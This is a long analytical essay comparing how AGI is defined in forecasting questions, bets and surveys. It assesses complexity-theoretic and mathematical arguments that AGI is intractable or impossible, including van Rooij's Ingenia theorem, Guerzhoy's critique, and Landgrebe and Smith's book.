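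Few definitions of AGI can settle a forecast or bet. Nobody can compute Legg and Hutter's score, and OpenAI's charter doesn't specify how to count work. People who write forecasting questions therefore tend to replace the definition with a few tasks, chosen in advance, that a system either completes or doesn't.

### Coffee and a degree

Some lists have only one task, such as Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's coffee test and Goertzel's robot student test. Both tasks seem to require many abilities. To make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, a robot has to find the machine, the coffee and a mug, work out what the buttons do, and avoid breaking anything. The robot student has to earn a degree, which takes years of varied work, and the university already has a procedure for deciding who passes.

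A company could train a robot on thousands of kitchens so that it passes the coffee test anywhere but can do nothing else. The test also doesn't specify how many kitchens the robot must try or how often it may fail. A narrow machine would find it harder to pass the robot student test, but a capable one could fail it too. A system that did all the coursework very well but couldn't walk to a lecture would not pass, although a person could earn the same degree online.

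### Four items and an Atari game

*When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, a question on Metaculus, defines AGI by four tasks. Metaculus is a site that combines its users' forecasts and scores their accuracy. The tasks were chosen to base the definition on established benchmarks and to be easy for a typical college-educated person. Metaculus later changed the question's title to refer to "weakly general AI".

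| Item | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| Turing test | reliably pass a test of the type that would win the silver Loebner Prize, an award for chatbots |
| Winograd schemas | score at least 90% on questions such as who "they" are in the sentence about the councillors and the demonstrators |
| SAT mathematics | reach the 75th percentile of students on the US college entrance exam, using only images of the pages |
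| Montezuma's Revenge | learn this Atari game from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play |

A single "unified" system has to do all four tasks, a rule meant to exclude a bundle of four specialised programs. For example, the system should be able to explain its answer to an exam problem or describe its progress in the game. The question resolves when someone demonstrates such a system or its developers make a "confident credible statement" that it meets the criteria. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote.

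In February 2026, the business professor Ethan Mollick claimed that AI had already met three of the four criteria, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test. The SAT claim is the safest, although the original question allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data and later wording omits that limit. GPT-3 is probably the wrong model to credit for the schemas, because it scored only about 78% on Winogrande, the set that Metaculus gives as an example. Later models appear to handle them easily.

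It is less clear whether AI has passed the Turing test. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) calls this test the hardest of the four items because it is the only adversarial one. GPT-4.5's success in five-minute chats does not show that it could reliably fool judges determined to catch it.

Montezuma's Revenge is the clearest obstacle. A bettor on Manifold cited the game and the "unified system" rule as reasons to bet against weak AGI by the end of 2025. Programs built to play Atari games aren't usually tested on exams, and companies that sell chatbots have little reason to train one to play a game from 1984. The item could therefore stay open because nobody has published an attempt, even if some system could do it. Recent scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that models can learn unfamiliar games, but those games are turn-based, while Montezuma's Revenge requires well-timed jumps.

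When the Manifold market opened, Metaculus users expected weakly general AI by 18 October 2025. In July 2026, the date on Metaculus's list of AGI questions was almost three years later, in August 2028, even though AI systems had been improving quickly. Forecasters had probably learned more about how the question would resolve than about the general ability of AI.

### The stronger Metaculus question

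Metaculus also asks when developers will announce the "first general AI system". A market on Manifold copies the criteria, which again require a single unified system. It must:

- pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges can send text, images and audio and try to unmask the machine
- assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, using suitable robotic hardware
- average at least 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each
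- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with its first answer

The question remains open because of the first two items, since the last two look easy for the strongest models of 2026. Two hours give a determined judge time to return to earlier answers, ask for help with a photograph and look for inconsistencies, which few interrogators tried in the five-minute games. The model car requires a robot with good hands and a good controller.

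80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers charity, criticises this definition as both too strict and too lax. Robotics lags behind other areas of AI, so a system might do remote jobs or help with scientific research before it could build the car. But the list includes no long projects or original science, so a system could meet every criterion and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

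### One model trained for the list

The rule requiring a unified system is easier to satisfy than it looks. A contribution to the Effective Altruism Forum, *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them would*, describes a hypothetical case in which someone fine-tunes GPT-5 (trains it further) on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and Montezuma's Revenge. The same network would do all three and could explain its answers, so it would count as unified. But the extra training would not have made it more general, and might have made it worse at unrelated tasks.

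The example leaves out the Turing test, the one item on the weaker list that lets a judge choose the questions. A developer who knows the other three can prepare for them directly, as Šprogar did when he tuned a simple learner to pass his own 12 tests. Preparing for a judge who may ask about anything is much harder. But this freedom also makes the item harder for a stranger to settle, because the result depends on who the judges are and how hard they try.

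Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a market on whether the stronger question will resolve because of a system that isn't really AGI. In April 2026 traders put the chance of that at 76%, but very little money was at stake. The outcome depends on whether the market's creator feels comfortable calling the system AGI, which other people can't look up.

### Eight tasks out of ten

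*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* describes a bet that gives judges more discretion. Gary Marcus, a sceptic about language models, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed the bet on 30 December 2024. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice; if not, Brundage will give $20,000 to one of Marcus's choice.

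| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language |
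| The most proficient people | write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

Marcus and Brundage agree that eight successes would be "strong evidence" of generality. A system that did all six tasks in the first two rows would still need two of the last four, which hardly any human could manage. Passing would therefore be much more convincing than passing Metaculus's weaker list. But a score of six or seven would be poor evidence against generality, since a system could match ordinary adults and experts at everything and still lose the bet for Brundage.

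The system can fail any two of the ten tasks and still pass, so one odd task cannot decide the bet alone. Marcus and Brundage also left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the result would not depend on unpredictable advances in hardware. They allowed some tailoring to each task, but not ten completely separate systems.

Both men must accept the judges, who can take months and consult anyone. The judges have to decide whether each task is feasible with about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has built a system to do it. This avoids the problem with Montezuma's Revenge, where AI can appear unable to do a task because nobody was interested in trying. But the judges may have to estimate what an untried system would do, and two honest panels could disagree.

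The mathematical task originally covered "arbitrary" proofs. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, Marcus and Brundage limited it to proofs that rely on results in, or close to, existing libraries of computer-checked mathematics. The system now has to convert the proofs in 20 papers from different areas, with no failures. If the papers were a random sample, 20 successes would support a failure rate below about 14% with 95% confidence. A panel can run this test, but passing it supports a much weaker claim than success on arbitrary proofs.

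The ten-to-one odds reflect Brundage's confidence, since a person betting their own money would need to be at least 20,000/22,000, or about 91%, sure of winning to accept them. But both men pledged to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the bet decides only who chooses the charities. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance, but that forecast predates nearly two years of progress.

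### The top tenth of every office profession

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

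This is far stricter than OpenAI's "most economically valuable work", because failure in a single occupation would disqualify a system. The institute compares systems with people's performance in 2025, which keeps the standard from rising as professionals use better tools.

Nobody is likely to test a system in every such occupation. The institute instead asked panellists how likely it is that more than half of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists by this definition. Anyone can settle that forecast by counting votes, but the votes record the panel's opinion rather than the system's performance. The panel could agree too early because a product impresses it, or too late because nobody has tested the system in some occupations, such as actuarial work.

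### The same word and different dates

The table gives the latest median dates for these questions.

| Event | Median date | Who answered, and when |
|---|---|---|
| One system meets all four criteria for weakly general AI | August 2028 | about 1,800 Metaculus users, July 2026 |
| One system meets all the criteria for the first general AI system | October 2032 | about 1,900 Metaculus users, July 2026 |
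| Most of the institute's panel agrees that AGI exists, if that happens before 2100 | 2050 | experts, April–May 2026 |
| The same event, with the same condition | 2047 | superforecasters, April–May 2026 |

The date for the stronger Metaculus question has been stable. Longterm Wiki's copy of the page from March 2026 shows a median of September 2032, one month earlier than the July median.

The institute's dates look earlier than they should because they assume that the panel will agree before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance of that happening, and the median date if it did was 2050. Combining these figures gives a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which happens between 2050 and 2065, since the experts put the conditional chance at 75% by 2065. This calculation is approximate because medians from different people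 don't combine exactly.

Different people answered the two questions, so wording does not explain the whole gap between 2032 and 2050. 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus attracts forecasters who are unusually interested in AI. In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, 33 superforecasters using Metaculus's definition gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers have to ask similar people different questions at the same time.

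### All tasks or all occupations

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has done this in its surveys of AI researchers. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. They asked 1,714 of them when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked 774 when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, defined as machines doing every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions excluded work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

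Grace and colleagues gave different versions of their questions to random subsets of the participants, so a large gap in their answers is unlikely to come from differences between the groups. The table shows the year by which the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
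| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2024 figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on results that AI Impacts published in September 2026. The survey went to 19,874 email addresses in December 2024, and the analysis covers 1,580 respondents. Portfolio notes that the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less in the journals and conferences from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

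Researchers in all four surveys expected full automation decades after high-level machine intelligence, which is strange. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence.

Grace and colleagues write that they "do not know" what causes the gap. If the two definitions describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect, where people answer differently because of how the question is worded. Participants may also have seen less connection between tasks and occupations than the definitions imply. The questions also differed in other ways. Only the one about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about full automation, participants estimated when the work of truck drivers,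 surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then did the same for an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just thought of one of the hardest jobs to automate may well give a later date for all jobs. The surveys can't show how much each difference mattered, because AI Impacts did not vary them separately.

The definitions are also easy to mix up. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the 69-year gap but describes high-level machine intelligence as carrying out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which is Müller and Bostrom's definition of the same term. The gap would be much less puzzling if AI Impacts had used that definition, because doing most professions as well as a typical person is far easier than doing all of them better and more cheaply.

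The question's format had a large effect on the answers, even when the definition stayed the same. Grace and colleagues gave half the participants a set of years and asked how likely each milestone was by those years, and gave the other half a set of probabilities and asked for the years. In the 2023 survey, participants given years put the 50% point for high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, while those given probabilities put it 17 years away.

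## The claim that learning human-like behaviour is intractable

Most of the experts in these surveys expect AGI this century, but van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argue that machine learning is astronomically unlikely to produce it within the next few decades. They accept for the sake of argument that human thinking is a form of computation, so some program must behave as people do. But they claim to prove that learning such a program from examples of human behaviour is intractable, because the time or data required grows too fast as situations become more complex.

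Van Rooij and colleagues use a behavioural standard for success that looks very lenient. A system passes if it does something a person might do slightly more often than it would by chance. However, the situations can be of any length and complexity, because they regard human abilities such as language and reasoning as unbounded in principle.

### Hard problems and easy cases

A completed sudoku is easy to check, but finding the solution can take a lot of trial and error. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve efficiently, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check efficiently. "Efficiently" means in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, n. The table shows how long two methods would take on a computer that performs a billion steps a second.

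| Size, n | Method that takes n³ steps | Method that takes 2^n steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 millionths of a second | a thousandth of a second |
| 60 | 0.2 thousandths of a second | 37 years |
| 100 | a thousandth of a second | 40 trillion years |

If P and NP were the same, some algorithm would make it trivial to solve enormous sudokus and break the best encryption (Quanta Magazine, 2023). Most researchers believe they are different, but nobody has proved it. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for solving it would also give an efficient method for every problem in NP. If P and NP are different, no NP-hard problem has an efficient solution.

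NP-hardness is a worst-case result. It rules out a method that is efficient on every case of a problem, but many cases may still be easy. A phone can solve any newspaper sudoku in an instant, even though sudoku on grids of unlimited size is NP-hard. SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all be true together, is also NP-hard. For example, the conditions for a guest list might include "Ann or Bob or Carla comes" and "Bob stays away or Dev comes or Ann comes". If every condition has only two alternatives, a fast method always works.

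### Dr. Ingenia's problem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can observe as many error-free examples of human behaviour as she likes, each pairing a situation with something a person did in it. She can use any learning method, including those nobody has invented yet. They argue that if even she cannot succeed efficiently, real engineers with messy internet data cannot either.

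The problem she has to solve is called AI-by-Learning. She is given a memory limit, K, and a way of sampling from D, the distribution of human behaviour. With a probability of at least δ(n), she must find a program A, no longer than K bits, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s | a situation drawn from D, described in at most n bits |
| A(s) | what the program does in that situation |
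| B | the set of all possible behaviours |
| B_s | the behaviours that people might show in situation s |
| \|B_s\| / \|B\| | the chance of picking a human behaviour at random |
| ε(n) (epsilon) | the margin by which the program must beat chance |
| δ(n) (delta) | the probability with which the learning method must succeed |

The margin and the probability can both be tiny, as long as they are "non-negligible", meaning they shrink no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Suppose there are 1,024 possible behaviours and people might show any of 256 of them in a given situation. A random choice is then human-like 25% of the time. If n is 100 and the margin and the probability are both 1/n², the program only has to be human-like 25.01% of the time, and the learning method may fail to find such a program in 9,999 out of 10,000 attempts. Nobody would call that program an AGI, but the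 low standard makes the result stronger, because if reaching 25.01% is intractable, so is reaching 99%.

Van Rooij and colleagues claim only that the search for the program is slow, and the program itself may still be fast. Pointing out that people think quickly does not refute them, because they allow that all human thinking may be efficient.

Unlike the halting problem, Dr. Ingenia's problem is decidable, because she could in principle try every program up to K bits long, with a time limit for each. The amount of data she would need is also reasonable. If K were 1,000, about 70,000 examples would almost certainly expose every program that errs in more than 1% of situations. But she would have to find a program that fits the examples among the roughly 2 × 10^301 programs of that length or shorter.

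### The proof

The proof uses another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies a stream of examples, each consisting of a string of n bits and a label that is either 0 or 1. They also give a number, k, and promise that one of two things is true:

- some efficient program of at most k bits predicts every label correctly
- no program of at most k bits is right more often than 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1

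The task is to determine which case holds. If n is 100 and c is 1/2, the limit in the second case is 1/2 + 1/2^10, or about 50.1%. Telling perfect prediction from guesswork can be hard because the examples do not reveal the program. The labels can look random to anyone who does not know the rule that produced them, as a message in a good code does to anyone without the key. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is NP-hard.

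Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had an efficient method for AI-by-Learning. She could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. She treats each string as a situation and its label as the behaviour, and sets K equal to k. There are two possible behaviours and one of them is right, so chance is 50%.
2. She runs her learning method many times, and it produces a program each time.
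3. She tests every program on new examples and keeps the best one.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, she answers that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, she answers that none does.

Suppose that whenever a perfect program exists, her method has a 1% chance of finding a program that is right 51% of the time. After 500 runs, she has a 99.3% chance of having found at least one. A million new examples are enough to distinguish 51% from 50.1% reliably. If no perfect program exists, none of her programs can be right more than 50.1% of the time, so the test will not mislead her. The number of runs and the number of examples both grow polynomially with n, so the procedure is efficient.

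But Perfect-vs-Chance has no efficient solution unless a widely held assumption is wrong. The assumption is that efficient algorithms that make random choices, and are allowed a small chance of error, cannot solve every problem in NP. It has to be slightly stronger than P ≠ NP because Dr. Ingenia relies on random samples. If it is true, her method cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia theorem.

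### From the theorem to "decoys"

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the near future will be a "decoy" that only seems human-like. They expect it to be wrong in exponentially many situations, however much it improves on earlier systems. They apply the same conclusion to single abilities such as language or perception, because people can use each one in an unlimited range of situations. They argue that building the abilities one at a time would not help, because an efficient way of making and joining the parts would be an efficient way of making the whole.

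Van Rooij and colleagues also claim that present systems already fail the theorem's low standard, which is hard to believe. Almost every random 20-word message is gibberish, whereas interrogators in five-minute chats usually took GPT-4.5's messages for a person's. It clearly beat chance there. They reply to such examples that anyone who finds a system very human-like is not testing it critically enough. More demanding tests do often reveal errors that no person would make. But if every good result is put down to a weak test, the argument depends entirely on the theorem, so it matters whether the theorem applies to human behaviour at all.

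### Guerzhoy's objection

The data in the proof do not have to come from people. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that van Rooij and colleagues use D in two senses. When they introduce Dr. Ingenia, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, D is whatever distribution the Perfect-vs-Chance problem supplies, provided a computer can sample from it efficiently. Their appendix describes a learning method that works "regardless of the distribution".

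Dr. Ingenia only needs a method that works on human behaviour, and such a method might fail completely on Hirahara's strings and labels. In step 2 of the proof, it would then produce useless programs, so she would learn nothing about Perfect-vs-Chance and there would be no contradiction.

Human behaviour is also far from arbitrary. Guerzhoy gives the example of chess, where people's moves depend on the rules. Photographs are regular too, because most show objects with edges and surfaces. A learner can exploit such regularities, but the distributions in the proof need not have any.

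Guerzhoy argues that the proof must be flawed because the same reasoning would make it intractable to learn to label ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Every step of the proof stays the same if the situations are photographs and the behaviours are labels, yet a neural network learned to label ImageNet well in 2012. A defender could answer that ImageNet's pictures are limited in size, while the theorem concerns what happens as n grows. Guerzhoy's simpler example avoids this objection. Learning to tell whether an image is darker or brighter than a fixed level is easy for images of any size, but the proof would apply to that task too.

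He compares the mistake to calling a particular SAT problem intractable because SAT is NP-hard in general. The particular problem might have only two alternatives in each condition, which would make it easy. Van Rooij and colleagues have not ruled out that human behaviour is one of the easy cases, though nobody has shown that it is.

This also undermines their claim that the theorem gives a lower limit on the difficulty of the real task. They made Dr. Ingenia's problem easier than a real engineer's by giving her perfect data and a low pass mark, but they also made it harder by requiring a method that can learn from any distribution. The theorem would give a lower limit only if all the changes had made the problem easier.

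The universal requirement in this definition is easy to overlook because it applies to the learning method, which has to handle every possible kind of data. A program for AI-by-Learning has to beat chance only on average, whereas Block's definition of intelligence covers every possible remark. The no-free-lunch theorems rule out a universal learner when data are limited. The Ingenia theorem adds a limit on computing time that applies even when a short, fast and perfect program exists and the data are sufficient to identify it.

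### What a repaired proof would need

Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable, and he does not claim that machine learning can achieve human-like AI. He thinks someone could try to repair the proof, but would first need a precise mathematical definition of "human-like". Without one, nobody can prove that solving AI-by-Learning for human data would solve a known hard problem.

Describing one exact distribution would not be enough to repair the proof either. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that a program that behaves as people do exists. One possible learning method has that program built in, ignores the data and prints the program. Given enough memory, this method would solve AI-by-Learning for human behaviour almost at once. Nobody knows how to write it, but a proof of intractability has to rule out every efficient method, known or not. A repaired proof would therefore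 have to describe a range of ways people might behave and show that no efficient method can learn all of them.

The repair would also have to account for inductive bias, a learning system's built-in preference for some patterns over others. The network that learned ImageNet was convolutional, which means it looked for the same small patterns in every part of an image. This makes such a network good at photographs and poor at data without that structure. Guerzhoy acknowledges that developers may never find a bias that suits human behaviour in general. But a proof would have to show that no suitable bias exists, or that nobody could find one efficiently.

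Another possible repair is to find a part of human behaviour that is provably hard to learn. People can follow algorithms, including cryptographic ones that scramble a message so thoroughly that the result looks random. A person could carry one out with pencil and paper, and a learner who saw only the original messages and the results would probably never infer the rule. However, the person's written working is also human behaviour, and a learner that sees each step has a much easier task. Omitting these steps from the data would make the problem hard but artificial. The learner might also have read a description of the algorithm, as a person would have to before using it. Guerzhoy therefore asks for a hard part of human behaviour that is interesting in its own right.

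*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) also argues from the origin of human beings that if no physical process can efficiently produce organisms with human-level language, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This is a good reply to the claim that every route to human-level intelligence is intractable. It has less force against the Ingenia theorem, where Dr. Ingenia has to reproduce the behaviour of an existing species from examples. Evolution did not have to do this, and could have led to many different intelligent animals.

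### Later versions of the claim

Van Rooij gave a more cautious version of the theorem in a talk before the paper appeared in a journal. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site about language and literature, reports that she said learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". That wording allows for inductive bias, which is an assumption about which models to prefer. But it still refers to human cognition, and the assumption missing from the proof is about the data.

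According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has also implied that the proof's restriction to distributions that a computer can sample from efficiently is important. This restriction excludes some data that no physical process could produce in a reasonable time, but it still allows gibberish that no person would write and the output of cryptographic algorithms. The remaining distributions are therefore still far more varied than human behaviour.

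In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), van Rooij and Guest repeat the claim that the 2024 paper showed that achieving human-level AI through machine learning is intractable. They add that the sun will die before anyone creates AGI this way. They do not explain why a result about arbitrary distributions should apply to human behaviour, so the objection remains unanswered.

Their remark about the sun would not follow even if the theorem applied. NP-hardness concerns how fast the work grows as n increases, and does not give a number of years for any particular n. A method that takes 1.0001^n steps is exponential, but it needs only about 22,000 steps when n is 100,000. As the forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* puts it, complexity theory is mainly about the limiting behaviour of fully general solutions. Estimating how long it would take to build a particular system requires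 knowing the actual growth rate and the size of the situations the system has to handle.

As Guerzhoy says, the proof establishes that some efficiently sampleable functions are not learnable, given the standard assumptions. Even when a distribution is efficiently sampleable and some short, fast program predicts it perfectly, no efficient method can always find a program that does even slightly better than chance. This limits universal learning machines, but human behaviour may or may not be one of the distributions on which learning fails.

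### A named set of tasks

In a footnote to the preprint of their 2026 article, van Rooij and Guest accept that AI systems may predict or mimic human performance on "well-circumscribed tasks". This concession matters because many definitions of AGI consist of such tasks. Metaculus's weaker question has four, Marcus and Brundage's bet has ten, and Hendrycks and colleagues test ten domains with tasks of limited length. If the list of tasks and the length of their inputs are fixed, n cannot grow, so a theorem about growing n does not rule out success on those tasks.

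A fixed list can still be very hard to complete. An engineer might fail because there are too few examples of three-month projects, or because training costs too much. But these are practical obstacles, and people can find out how serious they are by building and testing systems.

The standard of success also differs, because AI-by-Learning rewards a system for doing what people might do, while most task lists reward it for doing the task well. A winning chess move that no person would have considered counts as an error in AI-by-Learning but as a success in OpenAI's definition. A system that learns by playing millions of games against itself does not need examples of human behaviour, and the Ingenia theorem does not cover that method.

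Intractability can return when tasks have no size limit. A definition that required a system to solve sudokus of every size efficiently would be impossible to meet if P ≠ NP. But people cannot solve enormous sudokus either, so a definition that compares systems with people would not require this.

Van Rooij and Guest would probably not accept any such list as a definition of human-level AI. They distinguish tasks from capacities, and argue that good performance on psychologists' tasks does not explain a capacity such as reasoning or communication, which people use far outside the laboratory. This is a good reason not to read too much into a high score, including on the tests designed for people that Hendrycks and colleagues use. It is also a reason to prefer a broader definition, but it does not make the narrower ones intractable.

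## Landgrebe and Smith's argument that AGI is impossible

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that some program behaves as people do, but argue that nobody could find it in a reasonable time. Landgrebe and Smith make the stronger claim that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025). Jobst Landgrebe runs an AI software company, and Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. The 2025 book is a second edition and keeps the core argument of the first, published in 2022. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Landgrebe and Smith answer objections from mathematics and physics, and objections based on AI's rising benchmark scores.

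### Coping with the unfamiliar

Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) quotes Landgrebe and Smith's definition of AGI. An AI meets it if it either has intelligence at least equal to that of human beings or is "able to cope with problems that arise in the ..." around human beings about as adequately as they do. The second criterion is behavioural, since it depends only on how well a machine deals with problems. It doesn't limit which problems count, but the machine only has to handle them about as well as people do.

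In the 2026 essay, Landgrebe and Smith describe intelligence as the brain's ability to respond adequately to unpredictable processes "without any preparation". They presumably mean no preparation for that particular situation, since every adult has had decades of preparation of some kind. Like Chollet, they care about novelty more than skill. They accept that AlphaGo plays Go better than people, but deny that it is more intelligent, because it can't solve new kinds of problem.

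### The premises

Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human intelligence is a capacity of a complex system, the human organism in its surroundings.
2. Mathematics cannot provide adequate models of complex systems.
3. Computers can only run mathematical models, so a machine with human-level intelligence would need an adequate model of the system that produces it.
4. Therefore, nobody can build such a machine.

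Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", such as simple devices whose behaviour engineers can predict using physics and logic. The table describes the seven features of complex systems that Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, lists from the book.

| Feature | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Evolutionary character | parts come and go, and the system's boundaries shift |
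| Element-dependent interactions | different kinds of part play different roles, which can change |
| Force overlay | several basic physical forces act at once |
| Non-ergodicity | averages over all possible states do not show how the system will behave over time |
| Drivenness | outside energy keeps the system from settling down |
| Context-dependence | the border between the system and its surroundings keeps changing |
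| Chaos | small differences at the start can lead to large ones later |

Conversation is one of Landgrebe and Smith's main examples. *Computers will not acquire general intelligence* (Fjelland, 2024), a sympathetic discussion of their book, describes the problem of deciding how long to pause before speaking. The right length differs between a memorial dinner, a cocktail party and an argument among Parisian intellectuals. It also depends on the emotions involved, the other person's social standing and whether they have just looked at their phone. Each remark changes the situation for the next one.

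According to the passage from the book in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (Simon, 2024), a model is "adequate" if engineers can use it to build something that meets a given set of requirements. The model can be approximate as long as its errors don't matter for those requirements. For example, a voice assistant that pauses a tenth of a second too long may still be good enough for booking a table.

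### Averages and single histories

The 2026 essay gives most weight to non-ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters, in which each toss of a fair coin multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6. Averaged over all possible histories, the money grows by 5% a round, because the average of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05. Over one long history, the player loses about 5% a round, because a win and a loss together multiply the money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9.

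A player who starts with $100 and wins 50 of 100 rounds ends up with 100 × 0.9^50, or about 52 cents. The average over all possible players is 100 × 1.05^100, or about $13,150, because a few very lucky players win enormous sums.

This gamble is non-ergodic, yet it has an exact and simple mathematical model. Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this point and answer that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, because they lack such regular patterns. They argue that machine learning works only if the situations a system meets after training come from the same distribution as its training data. Human behaviour keeps producing new situations, so in their view this condition always fails.

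But non-ergodicity alone does not prevent learning. Suppose half the coins in a batch land heads 90% of the time, the other half land heads 10% of the time, and each player keeps one coin for life. The average over all players is 50% heads, but each player's long-run average is either 90% or 10%, so the process is non-ergodic by Landgrebe and Smith's definition. A learner trained on many players' records could still make good predictions about a new player's tosses after seeing a few of them. Learning fails when new situations differ from old ones in ways that can't be inferred from the training data.

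Even then, Landgrebe and Smith show only that good results in training give "no guarantee" of good results later. The same is true of people. Some drivers who move to a country with different road habits may have an accident in the first week, but most adapt.

### Simulating a brain

The 2026 essay answers theoretical objections based on what computers can do in principle. According to the universal approximation theorems, a simple neural network, if large enough, can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. If intelligent behaviour is such a function, some network can approximate it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorems do not show that training would ever find that network. They add that the theorems assume a fixed function, while human situations keep changing.

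Another objection relies on the physicist David Deutsch's principle that a universal quantum computer could simulate any finite physical system, which would include a brain. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists and accept that the mind is physical, but they answer that the principle is unproven. They add that a simulation would need the right equations and the starting state of roughly 10^26 particles, which nobody could measure.

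These are good replies to anyone who thinks the theorems show that AGI is within reach. But Landgrebe and Smith also say that even an exact simulation of a person's brain would not predict an open environment. The simulation wouldn't have to, because the person can't predict the environment either. If it responded as the person would, it would cope as well as the person does.

Landgrebe and Smith conclude that simulation can be possible in principle despite the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models. This claim is much weaker than mathematical impossibility. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, had already objected that their evidence shows only that no known mathematics models complex systems, while they claim that no mathematics ever could. They have no impossibility proof like the one for the halting problem. According to Rapaport, they answer in the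 book that the necessary discoveries would have to go further than the invention of calculus, and that leading physicists have ruled them out. He calls this an appeal to authority.

In a review that shares the book's title, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Saba (2022) finds most of the argument convincing but remarks that "never" is a very long time.

### The benchmark audits

Landgrebe and Smith answer the objection based on benchmark scores by citing audits of the benchmarks. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems taken from real projects. They report that OpenAI audited 138 problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), including tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory, and in February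 2026 said it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark.

Memorised solutions make models look better than they are, while tests that reject correct code make them look worse. The auditors chose problems that a model had failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark.

Leading models scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, which includes problems from private code, when it was released in 2025. Comparable models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the SWE-bench Pro tasks are also longer and harder, which explains part of the gap.

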